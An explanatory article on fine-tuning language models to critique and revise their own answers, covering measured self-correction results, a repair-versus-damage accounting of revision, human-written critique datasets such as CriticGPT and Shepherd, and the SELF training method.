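# Teaching Language Models to Critique and Revise Their Own Answers by Fine-Tuning

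## What self-feedback is and how it is measured

Fine-tuning on critiques trains a language model to find and fix mistakes in its own answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. If it makes a mistake early in a calculation, that mistake becomes part of the text it uses to produce the later steps.

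Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of example texts. For each example, the training program compares the model's predictions with the actual text, token by token, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that text more probable. For instance, a developer who wants short answers fine-tunes the model on short answers. In critique training, each example contains a question, an answer that may be wrong, a critique of that answer, and often a revision. A critique is a written assessment of what is wrong with an answer, and often of whether the answer is right overall. A revision is a new version of the answer, based on the old one and usually on a critique.

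Self-feedback is a critique that a model writes of its own answer. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example, in which a model must work out the price per razor when a shopper buys two packs of four at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. Google's PaLM 2 charged for both packs, subtracted the coupon and answered 75 cents. When the researchers prompted it to assess that answer, it wrote that the second pack was free, so the shopper paid $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and it judged the answer "incorrect". Self-correction is the whole process of answering, judging the answer and revising it. PaLM 2 would have completed a round of self-correction if it had then rewritten its solution to reach 25 cents. Unless stated otherwise, self-correction uses no outside information, such as test results or the known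 answer.

In critique training, the model first learns from examples how to judge and correct answers. (The SELF method, one version of this approach, calls these abilities meta-skills.) It then answers new questions, critiques and revises its own answers, and trains on the revised versions, with little or no further help from people. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, distinguishes feedback that improves a single answer without changing the model from feedback that changes the weights and so affects every later answer. Critique training combines the two, because each critique improves one answer and training on many improved answers changes the model. If revision makes answers worse on balance, though, the model trains on worse answers than its own first attempts.

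### Prompting before training

The easiest way to get self-feedback is to prompt a model for it, without any training. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) put a few examples of useful feedback in a model's prompt and had it criticise its own output. They then gave the criticism back to the model, asked for a better version, and repeated the cycle up to four times. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. In dialogue writing with GPT-4, judges preferred the refined reply 74.6% of the time and the first reply 25.4%.

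Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4's score on school word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, where ChatGPT's critique amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5%, so the models could fix some of their errors but mostly did not notice them.

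In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can correct their own answers without outside feedback, which they named intrinsic self-correction. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again. On a sample of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look plausible and the request to review seems to have pushed the model towards them. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

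They also questioned one of the gains in *Self-Refine*. The task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt had stated this requirement clearly. With a clearer first prompt, ChatGPT scored 81.8 on its first answer, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Part of the earlier improvement therefore came from the clearer instructions in the feedback prompt.

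Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer to begin with. The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, substituting a number into an equation takes less work than solving for the number. A second look can help when checking is easier, but it may not when checking means solving the problem again.

Results from 2026 fit this reply fairly well. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) prompted five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to revise their answers without help. The largest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, which require finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and revision removed about 66% of the models' errors on average.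 Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on the puzzles but fell from 35.0% to 34.5% on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Averaged over the five models, revision helped on every benchmark, contrary to what the title of Huang and colleagues' paper suggests.

Revision works less well for smaller and older models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request with 11 models on the yes-or-no questions, and accuracy fell on average with every wording.

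The benefit of prompting depends heavily on the task and the model, and in 2023 the weak point seemed to be models' judgement of their own answers. This made training attractive, since models that judge their answers poorly when prompted might learn to do it well from thousands of examples. However, training them to imitate corrections often fails to teach the skill.

### Counting repairs and damage

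First-answer accuracy is the share of problems a model solves before it revises, and revised accuracy is the share it solves afterwards. The net gain is revised accuracy minus first-answer accuracy, which equals the repair rate minus the damage rate. The repair rate is the share of all problems that revision changes from wrong to right, and the damage rate is the share of all problems that it changes from right to wrong.

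A model might solve 60 of 100 problems at first, then repair 8 of its 40 wrong answers and spoil 5 of its 60 right ones when it revises. Its first-answer accuracy is 60% and its revised accuracy is 63%. As shares of all 100 problems, its repair rate is 8% and its damage rate is 5%. A model that repaired 3 answers and spoiled none would also reach 63%, but training it further would be very different because there would be no damage to reduce.

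Papers use different denominators for repairs and damage. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, and Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, count both as fractions of all problems. Zhang divides repairs by the number of answers that were wrong at first and damage by the number that were right at first, which would turn the 8% and 5% in the example above into 20% and 8.3%. The choice can change how serious the damage looks. When Zhang's Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems, it repaired 381 and spoiled 44, or 28.9% and 3.3% of all problems. But the model had solved only 230 problems at first, so it spoiled 19.1% of its correct answers. Both conventions are sound, but a reader comparing papers that use different ones has to convert one set of figures.

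If a paper reports only the accuracies before and after revision, readers can work out the difference between the number of answers corrected and the number made wrong, but not always either number. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, examined Huang and colleagues' GPT-4 result, in which the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. GPT-4 must have made eight more answers wrong than it corrected, but it could have corrected anywhere from none to all of the nine that were wrong at the start.

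Scoring can also make revision look more effective than it is. Scoring programs usually extract a final answer from the model's text and mark the problem wrong if they find none. A model that runs out of space on its first attempt and finishes on its second will then appear to have corrected itself. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated such cases from those in which both answers were readable. Across 14 combinations of model and task, they forced a readable answer out of the reasoning each model had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect among readable answers. In a smaller check on two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, readable answers contributed no net change, even where total accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. An improvement from revision is therefore hard to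 interpret without a count of the unreadable answers before and after it.

### When revision pays

Repair and damage rates describe what happened. To see why it happened, it helps to split each of them into a judgement and an act of revision. Suppose the model revises an answer only if its critique flags the answer as wrong, and keeps every other answer unchanged. Five quantities then fix the outcome:

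- *a*, first-answer accuracy
- *h*, the share of wrong answers that the model flags
- *s*, the chance that revising a flagged wrong answer makes it right
- *f*, the share of right answers that the model falsely flags
- *d*, the chance that revising a falsely flagged right answer spoils it

A fraction 1 − a of the problems start out wrong. The model flags a share h of these and mends a share s of those it flags, so the repair rate is (1 − a)·h·s. A fraction a start out right, the model flags f of them by mistake and spoils d of the flagged ones, so the damage rate is a·f·d. The expected gain in accuracy is the difference:

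gain = (1 − a)·h·s − a·f·d

Chen and colleagues give the same identity for a model that revises only when its confidence falls below a threshold. A prompt that makes the model revise every answer is the special case where h and f both equal 1.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on a. Let h = 0.72, s = 0.2, f = 0.2 and d = 0.5. This critic flags most wrong answers and few right ones, and its revisions succeed one time in five. For 1,000 problems the results are:

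| First-answer accuracy | Wrong answers mended | Right answers spoiled | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 108 | 25 | 33.3% |
| 59% | 59 | 59 | 59.0% |
| 90% | 14 | 90 | 82.4% |

The same skill at judging and correcting answers raises a weak model's accuracy by about 8 points and lowers a strong model's by about 8, because most of the strong model's answers are already right and revision can spoil them. Revision starts to do harm when first-answer accuracy exceeds a = h·s / (h·s + f·d), here 59%, where h·s is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and f·d is the chance of spoiling a right one. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) applies an equivalent rule to the facts that a single answer must contain, so repair is worthwhile only if a large enough share of them is missing or wrong. Reitich's general rule is that the chance of correcting a wrong answer must be at least 3 times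 the chance of spoiling a right one at 75% first-answer accuracy, and at least 19 times at 95%.

The break-even point also matters for repeated revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyzes many rounds of revision, assuming that the model sees only its latest answer and that its chances of keeping a right answer or correcting a wrong one stay the same. Under these assumptions, the probability of a right answer settles at a fixed level. If every question behaved like the invented numbers above, that level would be the same 59%, and further rounds would move a model's accuracy toward it from above or below. GPT-4's steady decline in Huang and colleagues' test fits this pattern, but GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% and then recovered to 90.0%.

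The formula only restates measured results. It can predict new ones only if the rates carry over from one setting to another, and they may not. A stronger model's remaining errors are likely to be its hardest ones, so h and s could fall as a rises. It is also hard to raise h alone, because a critic that flags answers more readily flags more right ones too. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) reports such a trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones when researchers steered models by prompting. Zhang likewise found that more forceful instructions to switch answers increased damage more than repairs.

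Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined ten agents, models that carry out computing tasks by typing commands. The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected, while about 90% of right solutions passed their checks. On average, final accuracy was 25 points higher than that of the first complete solution. These agents can run tests and read the results, however, so the figures do not describe unaided self-correction. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the system flagged 82% of wrong molecular formulas and, once given a reference value, corrected 97% of those. These rates implied that errors would fall from 22% to 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

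### Whose answer, and with what help

Many tests of critique conveniently use answers written by another model, but h and f for another model's answers may differ from h and f for one's own. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six vision-language models judged wrong answers to medical questions. Each model saw wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and for errors that fool every judge, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. This is probably because whatever led a model to misread a scan the first time still affects it when it looks again. When models solved the question again without seeing the candidate answer, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases.

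How easily a model finds an error depends on how subtle the error is, as well as on who wrote the answer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult open-ended mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at finding errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's work, and both found errors more easily in the work of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Strong models make mistakes that are hard even for other models to find. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model given wrong answers from elsewhere abandoned those unrelated to the question 99% of the time and plausible ones 75% of the time. A high score for criticising other models' obvious mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a model can assess its own answers.

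Outside help during revision changes the measurement just as much. If the model is told which answers are wrong and revises only those, then h = 1 and f = 0, so the damage term vanishes and accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues also tested this, using the known answers to decide when to stop revising, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on the problems where unaided revision had lowered it. This result measures s, the model's ability to fix an error once it has been pointed out, but not whether the model would have noticed the error itself.

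Even s can be low. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model solved 94% of 500 problems. Of its 30 wrong solutions, the model recognised 17 as wrong, corrected 5 unaided and corrected 8 when told which step had failed. With only 30 cases, each figure is very uncertain. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a similar result on multiple-choice questions. One model scored 75.0% on the first pass, 74.1% after unaided reflection and 77.6% when knowledge of the right answers guided the revision. Even with that guidance, the model corrected 17% of its wrong answers, while a random second guess would have corrected 33%. Some errors occur because the model lacks knowledge, and as Tayal and colleagues observe, self-feedback cannot identify what is missing.

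## Critiques written by people

The most direct way to teach a model to judge answers is to train it on judgements written by people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, before the prompting experiments described above. They hired contractors to criticise a model's answers, then fine-tuned models to reproduce the criticisms. They mainly wanted to help human evaluators. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, so training can reward flaws that raters miss. A model that points out flaws could make the ratings more reliable. The same models also criticised and revised their own answers, so the work was an early test of whether critique training leads to self-correction.

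### Six tasks in one model

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. One passage was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The question was about the story's setting, and the answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game, and the revised answer did.

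The corpus covers more than 6,000 such questions on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Saunders and colleagues collected it in rounds. Labellers first wrote questions and summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Labellers then criticised and revised that model's summaries. Once a model could write critiques, labellers judged whether its critiques were helpful. The labellers' critiques therefore dealt with mistakes that models had made. They matched each model's own mistakes only loosely, though, because models of every size learned from the same corpus, and most of the criticised answers came from the more capable models.

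A single model learned all six tasks together, so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the writer of the answers. Labellers supplied these training examples for topic-based summarisation:

| Task | What the model reads besides the passage | What it learns to write | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | A summary | 6,235 |
| Flaw detection | Question, answer | Whether the answer has a flaw | 31,279 |
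| Critique | Question, answer | A critique | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful | 41,724 |
| Revision with critique | Question, answer, critique | A new answer | About 7,160 |
| Revision without critique | Question, answer | A new answer | About 7,160 |

Most of these examples contain text that the model should read but not imitate, such as a flawed summary. The researchers therefore masked every token except those of the human demonstration. The model still reads the masked tokens when it predicts later ones, but how well it predicts them does not affect its weights. In a critique example, the model learns to write only the labeller's verdict and critique, not the flawed summary.

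For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers divided the probability the model gave to "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". This produces a flaw score for an answer and a helpfulness score for a critique. Every critique in the corpus follows the verdict "Yes", so a model trained this way will find fault even with a perfect answer if someone asks for a critique. That makes the flaw score important for deciding when to ask for one.

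### What the trained critics achieved

To test the critiques, the researchers asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for labellers working alone.

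Many of the extra flaws were minor, and the labellers might have just accepted the model's suggestions. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones valid. The help therefore led to more critiques of nearly the same quality.

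The researchers also compared five models of different capability. Labellers could find no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than smaller models did, even though their summaries were harder to fault. People's critiques were still helpful considerably more often than the best model's. On simpler artificial tasks, such as addition, the effect of size was less clear, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

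Revision improved the larger models' summaries but not the small models'. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. The results were possibly even better when the model wrote eight direct revisions, without critiques, and kept the one with the best flaw score. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using the model's yes-or-no judgements to pick good critiques and revisions.

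### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

A model might give an answer a bad flaw score and still fail to write down what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues looked for such cases by measuring three abilities on the same scale, the quality of the answer that each one delivers:

- Generation (G): the model writes one answer.
- Discrimination (D): the model writes two answers and the researchers keep the one with the better flaw score.
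- Critique (C): the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

If D is higher than C, the model is better at picking out good answers with its scores than with its written critiques. This would suggest that it detects some flaws that it doesn't mention in its critiques.

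D was higher than C by about the same amount at every model size for topic-based summarisation, and it was also higher for satisfiability puzzles. But C was higher for adding six-digit numbers, answering reading-comprehension questions and, according to the paper's appendix, sorting words alphabetically.

A gap between C and D is hard to interpret, whichever is higher. When measuring C, a person (or, in the artificial tasks, a program) throws out invalid critiques, so the model can guess at flaws without penalty, while D depends on the model's score alone. C can therefore exceed D even if the model describes nothing that its score misses. D can also be higher when the model has no specific knowledge that it leaves unstated. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's answers tend to have flaws.

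Two further tests on summaries suggest that critiques lag behind detection. People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but their choices were apparently still not as good as the answers selected using the flaw score. The flaw score also distinguished honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones better than the helpfulness score of the model's best critique did, however many critiques the model wrote.

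A later OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reports contrary evidence. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that reviews code, and separate classifiers that predict whether code has been tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This means that a classifier's score is not an upper limit on the flaws a model can describe. It does not show that the critic is better overall, since any two imperfect detectors will disagree on some cases. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to bring out what a model can detect.

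### Planted bugs and invented ones

People helped train CriticGPT mostly by ranking critiques. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This method avoids copying human critiques, but it requires people who can tell a good critique from a bad one, and a contractor who has not found the bug in a program cannot easily tell that a critique has missed it.

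McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The people ranking critiques then knew of at least one flaw that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug, and critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse.

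The drawback is that the bugs people plant differ from the ones models produce. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot, and CriticGPT learned not to mention kinds of error that people rarely planted.

By 2024, a model called CriticGPT was catching many more planted bugs in code than human contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors made fewer comments, and some lacked knowledge of the software libraries involved. But their critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

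A critique with more comments is more likely to catch the real bug but also to report a false one. McAleese and colleagues adjust this trade-off with a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus for each comment to each critique's quality score, and picks the one with the highest total. Raising the bonus gives more thorough critiques with more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts achieved a better balance than the models did at any setting.

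In the formula for the gain from revision, missed flaws lower *h* and invented flaws can raise *f*, so it takes fewer invented flaws to cancel the gain for a strong model than for a weak one.

In one harder test, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming-contest problem. An early version of the critic had critiqued both solutions. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, and the critic could not spot the bugs in them either.

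### Forum replies and expert critiques

People also write critiques unpaid on internet forums. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) treated forum posts as questions, comments on them as answers, and replies to those comments as critiques. They used Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 16 sections of Reddit, such as those for physics and cooking questions. Many replies are jokes or follow-up questions, so the researchers searched for replies that contained phrases such as "incorrect" or "you're right", or that had led someone to edit the answer. They used votes as a rough check on accuracy. A reply that claimed to find an error needed more votes than the answer it criticised. The resulting critiques were varied and informative but not always polite. In one training example, a user calls an answer about Internet Explorer "obviously wrong".

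Wang and colleagues added 1,317 critiques by paid experts, who saw the correct answer next to the one they were criticising. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on about 8,000 carefully filtered human critiques from both sources. Human judges preferred the resulting critic, Shepherd, to SelFee in 59.7% of comparisons, although SelFee was the same base model fine-tuned on 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT.

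Shepherd roughly tied with ChatGPT, winning 49.6% of comparisons. It made very helpful suggestions more often than ChatGPT did, but it also more often gave the wrong verdict on whether an answer was right. Wrong verdicts are a more serious problem in self-correction than less helpful suggestions, because they cause a model to keep its wrong answers or change its right ones.

Human critiques can also improve a model that isn't trained to write critiques. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected critiques of 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Each critique named the summary's most important shortcoming. An OpenAI model used each critique to write five revisions of the summary, and the researchers kept the revision that the model rated best at incorporating the critique. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write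 that revision from the post, without the first summary or the critique.

Evaluators preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The difference is small, given standard errors of 1.7 points, but surprising because the human summaries were generally better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 could already predict the revisions more easily than the human summaries, which may have made the revisions easier to learn from.

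Critiques accounted for only part of the improvement. Evaluators preferred a revision to the first summary 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique, and 63.9% when it had one. Choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%, so selection added about as much as the critique, much as it had for Saunders and colleagues. Smaller models could barely use feedback. When told to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%.

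### Cost, agreement and recent use

The chip company Nvidia was still collecting human critiques in 2025, and on a much larger scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries to criticise answers to open-ended requests, and forbade them to use language models. The work in each project looked like this:

| Work | What people wrote | Cost or labour | Agreement |
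|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | 15,277 critiques of summaries | Up to about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary | About 75% on which of two critiques was better |
| Scheurer and colleagues | 5,000 critiques for training, plus comparisons and ideal summaries | $40,000, including evaluations | 70% on which of two summaries was better |
| Wang and colleagues, *Shepherd* | 1,317 expert critiques | $8 quoted per example | One annotator per example |
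| McAleese and colleagues | Planted bugs, rankings and some critiques | About 50 minutes per critique | Higher when annotators had a known bug to refer to |
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3* | Critiques of 81,642 answers and revisions of 14,461 | Three to five annotators per answer | Researchers kept the three closest verdicts |

Two people choosing at random between two texts would agree half the time, so agreement of 70% or 75% is modest. Some critiques are also hard to check. One critique in the Shepherd evaluation replaced nonenal with nonanal as the compound that causes old people's body odour, and published studies have linked both to the odour.

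People miss flaws as well. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, then asked people to review those in which it reported a problem. The reviewers agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

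Nvidia's researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on the critiques and another on the revisions. When these two models criticised and revised the original model's answers, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 62.4 to 74.8. This method comes close to self-correction, since all three are versions of one model. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests and corrects for the length of answers, the score rose only from 35.0 to 36.9. The revised answers tended to be longer, which may explain part of the gain on Arena Hard. The two fine-tuned models also raised the Arena Hard score of the stronger Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B from 85.0 to 87.0, though the margins of error overlapped. When the researchers only prompted Nemotron to criticise and revise its own answers, its score fell from 85.0 to 84.6.

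A stronger model such as GPT-4 can write critiques more cheaply than people can, and since CriticGPT it has been hard to argue that people find more flaws. But critiques written by people still contain fewer invented problems, at least in code review. People can also deliberately insert an error into an answer and confirm what it is. For open-ended requests, people provide the standard for judging answers, because a good answer is one that helps its reader.

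In the most recent work, *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human critiques from 12,000 *HelpSteer3* examples and collected no new ones, describing good human critiques as costly and scarce. They trained critics to compare two answers and say which is better. A critic can get this right by luck half the time, so rewarding correct verdicts alone also rewards bad reasons. Simply fine-tuning on the human critiques lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3 4B but raised it from 63.1% to 65.2% for Gemma 3 12B.

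Li and colleagues did better by using the human critiques to train a second model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of answers should cover. During reinforcement learning, the critic earned extra reward for covering these points correctly. Accuracy reached 69.2% for Qwen3 and 70.3% for Gemma. The extra reward also reduced the share of Gemma's correct verdicts that rested on reasons largely disagreeing with the human critique, from 25.8% to 17.1%. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as the researchers increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000.

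## Fine-tuning on a stronger model's critiques: the SELF method

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided the cost of human labellers in *SELF* by having GPT-4 criticise the answers of Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. They then fine-tuned Vicuna on GPT-4's output. At the time, self-correction looked like an ability that only the largest models had. Vicuna lacked it, and its accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 16.43% to 15.63% when the researchers prompted it to revise its answers. They wanted to teach Vicuna to judge and revise its own answers so that it could later train on the revised ones.

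### How GPT-4 wrote the corpus

Each training example takes three steps to make:

1. Vicuna answers a question.
2. GPT-4 reads the question and the answer, analyses the answer step by step, and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
3. GPT-4 repeats the answer if it judged it correct, and otherwise writes a revised one.

For mathematics, Lu and colleagues used 3,500 questions from GSM8K's training set and 2,000 from two older collections that serve as training data for SVAMP, a test of short arithmetic word problems. For general conversation, they used 6,000 exchanges from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. An answer to a request such as planning a holiday is hard to judge as simply correct or incorrect, so GPT-4 scored the conversational answers from 1 to 10 and improved any that scored below 10.

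GPT-4 did not see the known answers to the mathematics problems, so it had to judge Vicuna's work by solving each problem itself. It had solved more than nine in ten GSM8K problems in the prompting experiments described earlier. GPT-4 could be a useful teacher even though unaided revision had lowered its own accuracy, because most of Vicuna's errors, unlike GPT-4's own, were on problems that GPT-4 found easy. Vicuna has no such advantage when it judges its own answers after training.

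The critiques address Vicuna's own mistakes, but training then changes which mistakes the model makes. Vicuna also probably learned to imitate many more verdicts of "incorrect" than of "correct", since five in six of its GSM8K answers were wrong if it did about as well on the training questions as on the test.

Lu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate corpus in which Vicuna wrote three answers to each question and learned to pick the best one before revising it. Vicuna scored 27.29% after revision with this corpus and 28.28% with the simple version. With about twice as many questions, it scored 32.14% and 32.98%, respectively. The researchers therefore kept the simple version, which also takes less compute to run.

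### A right verdict with an incomplete diagnosis

One question in the corpus is how many times Greg's alarm clock rings in total. It rings four times at first, then three times as many, then half as many as the second time. The right answer is 4 + 12 + 6 = 22.

Vicuna restated the question accurately but then wrote 4 + 3·3 + 2·2 = 24. The second and third terms should be 3·4 and 12/2, and the sum as written is 17, not 24.

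GPT-4's critique correctly calculates the 12 rings and the 6 rings, substitutes them for Vicuna's terms, and gives the verdict "incorrect". The revised answer is 22. But the critique never mentions the faulty addition. It quotes Vicuna's whole equation, including the false total, and objects only that the total number of rings is different. It also begins by saying that the answer interprets the problem correctly, even though Vicuna turned "three times as long" into 3·3.

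The omission does no harm here, because correcting the terms means adding them again. It could matter in an answer where the terms are right and only the sum is wrong. If a student model is trained on many critiques like this one, its examples show how to solve the problem again and compare the results, but may rarely show how to check the steps in the original answer.

Even a strong model often gave incomplete diagnoses. For *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had people mark 2,999 solutions to GSM8K problems and altered versions of them, noting the first wrong step in each faulty solution and why it was wrong. They then asked language models to do the same. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, flagged 91.8% of the wrong solutions but identified both the first error and the reason for only 46.3%, about half of those it flagged.

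An, Ma and colleagues (2023) got a better result from an easier test in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*. They had GPT-4 correct wrong GSM8K solutions by Llama 2 70B, and rated 50 of the corrections by hand. They judged 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor, where "poor" meant that GPT-4 had missed the wrong step or explained it unreasonably. However, they had first discarded corrections that ended in a wrong answer, and they had shown GPT-4 four worked examples. In SELF, GPT-4 had neither worked examples nor an answer key, so its critiques were probably less reliable than the ones An and colleagues rated.

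### The three terms of the loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Write x for the question, y for Vicuna's first answer, c for GPT-4's critique and y′ for the revised answer. P(c | x, y) is the probability that the model gives to the critique when it has read the question and the first answer. SELF's loss for one example is then:

loss = −[ log P(c | x, y) + log P(y′ | x, y, c) + β · log P(y′ | x) ]

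The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is a sum with one term per token. A token the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one it gives 0.5 adds 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the target tokens more probable.

The first term trains the model to critique an answer. In the alarm-clock example, the model reads the question and the answer of 24, and learns to produce the critique. The second term trains it to revise: it reads the question, the answer of 24 and the critique, and learns to produce the answer of 22. In the third term, the model reads only the question and learns to produce the answer of 22, which is ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4's revised answers. The weight β sets how much this third term counts relative to the other two. If β were zero, the model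 would never practise answering a question from scratch.

Vicuna's first answer appears only to the right of the vertical bars, as part of the model's input. Because it is never a training target, training does not make the flawed answer of 24 more likely. Saunders and colleagues used masking for the same purpose.

This protection fails when GPT-4 judges a wrong answer correct. Whenever GPT-4 judges an answer correct, the revised answer is a copy of the first one and becomes a training target. If the verdict is right, the second term teaches the model to leave good answers alone. But if the answer is wrong, the model trains on the mistake twice, once as a revision and once as a direct answer.

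Lu and colleagues updated all of Vicuna's weights in three passes through the corpus, using eight GPUs. At test time, the trained model generates the answer, the critique and the revision itself, so each question requires three pieces of text instead of one.

### What the critiques added

Training on the revised answers alone amounts to keeping only the third term. Comparing that model with the full version therefore shows what the two critique terms contribute. These are the results on GSM8K:

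| What Vicuna-7B trained on | First-answer accuracy | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.43% | 15.63% |
| Revised answers alone | 24.49% | 24.44% |
| Critiques and revised answers by GPT-3.5 | 24.84% | 25.22% |
| Critiques and revised answers by GPT-4 | 25.39% | 28.28% |
| The same by GPT-4, with 7,500 questions | 31.23% | 32.98% |

Accuracy rose by 11.85 points from the untrained model's first answers to the revised answers of the model trained on GPT-4's critiques. Training on GPT-4's revised answers alone raised first-answer accuracy by 8.06 points. Adding the critiques to the training data raised it by another 0.90, and having the model revise its answers added the remaining 2.89. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a better model's solutions, and about a quarter came from self-correction.

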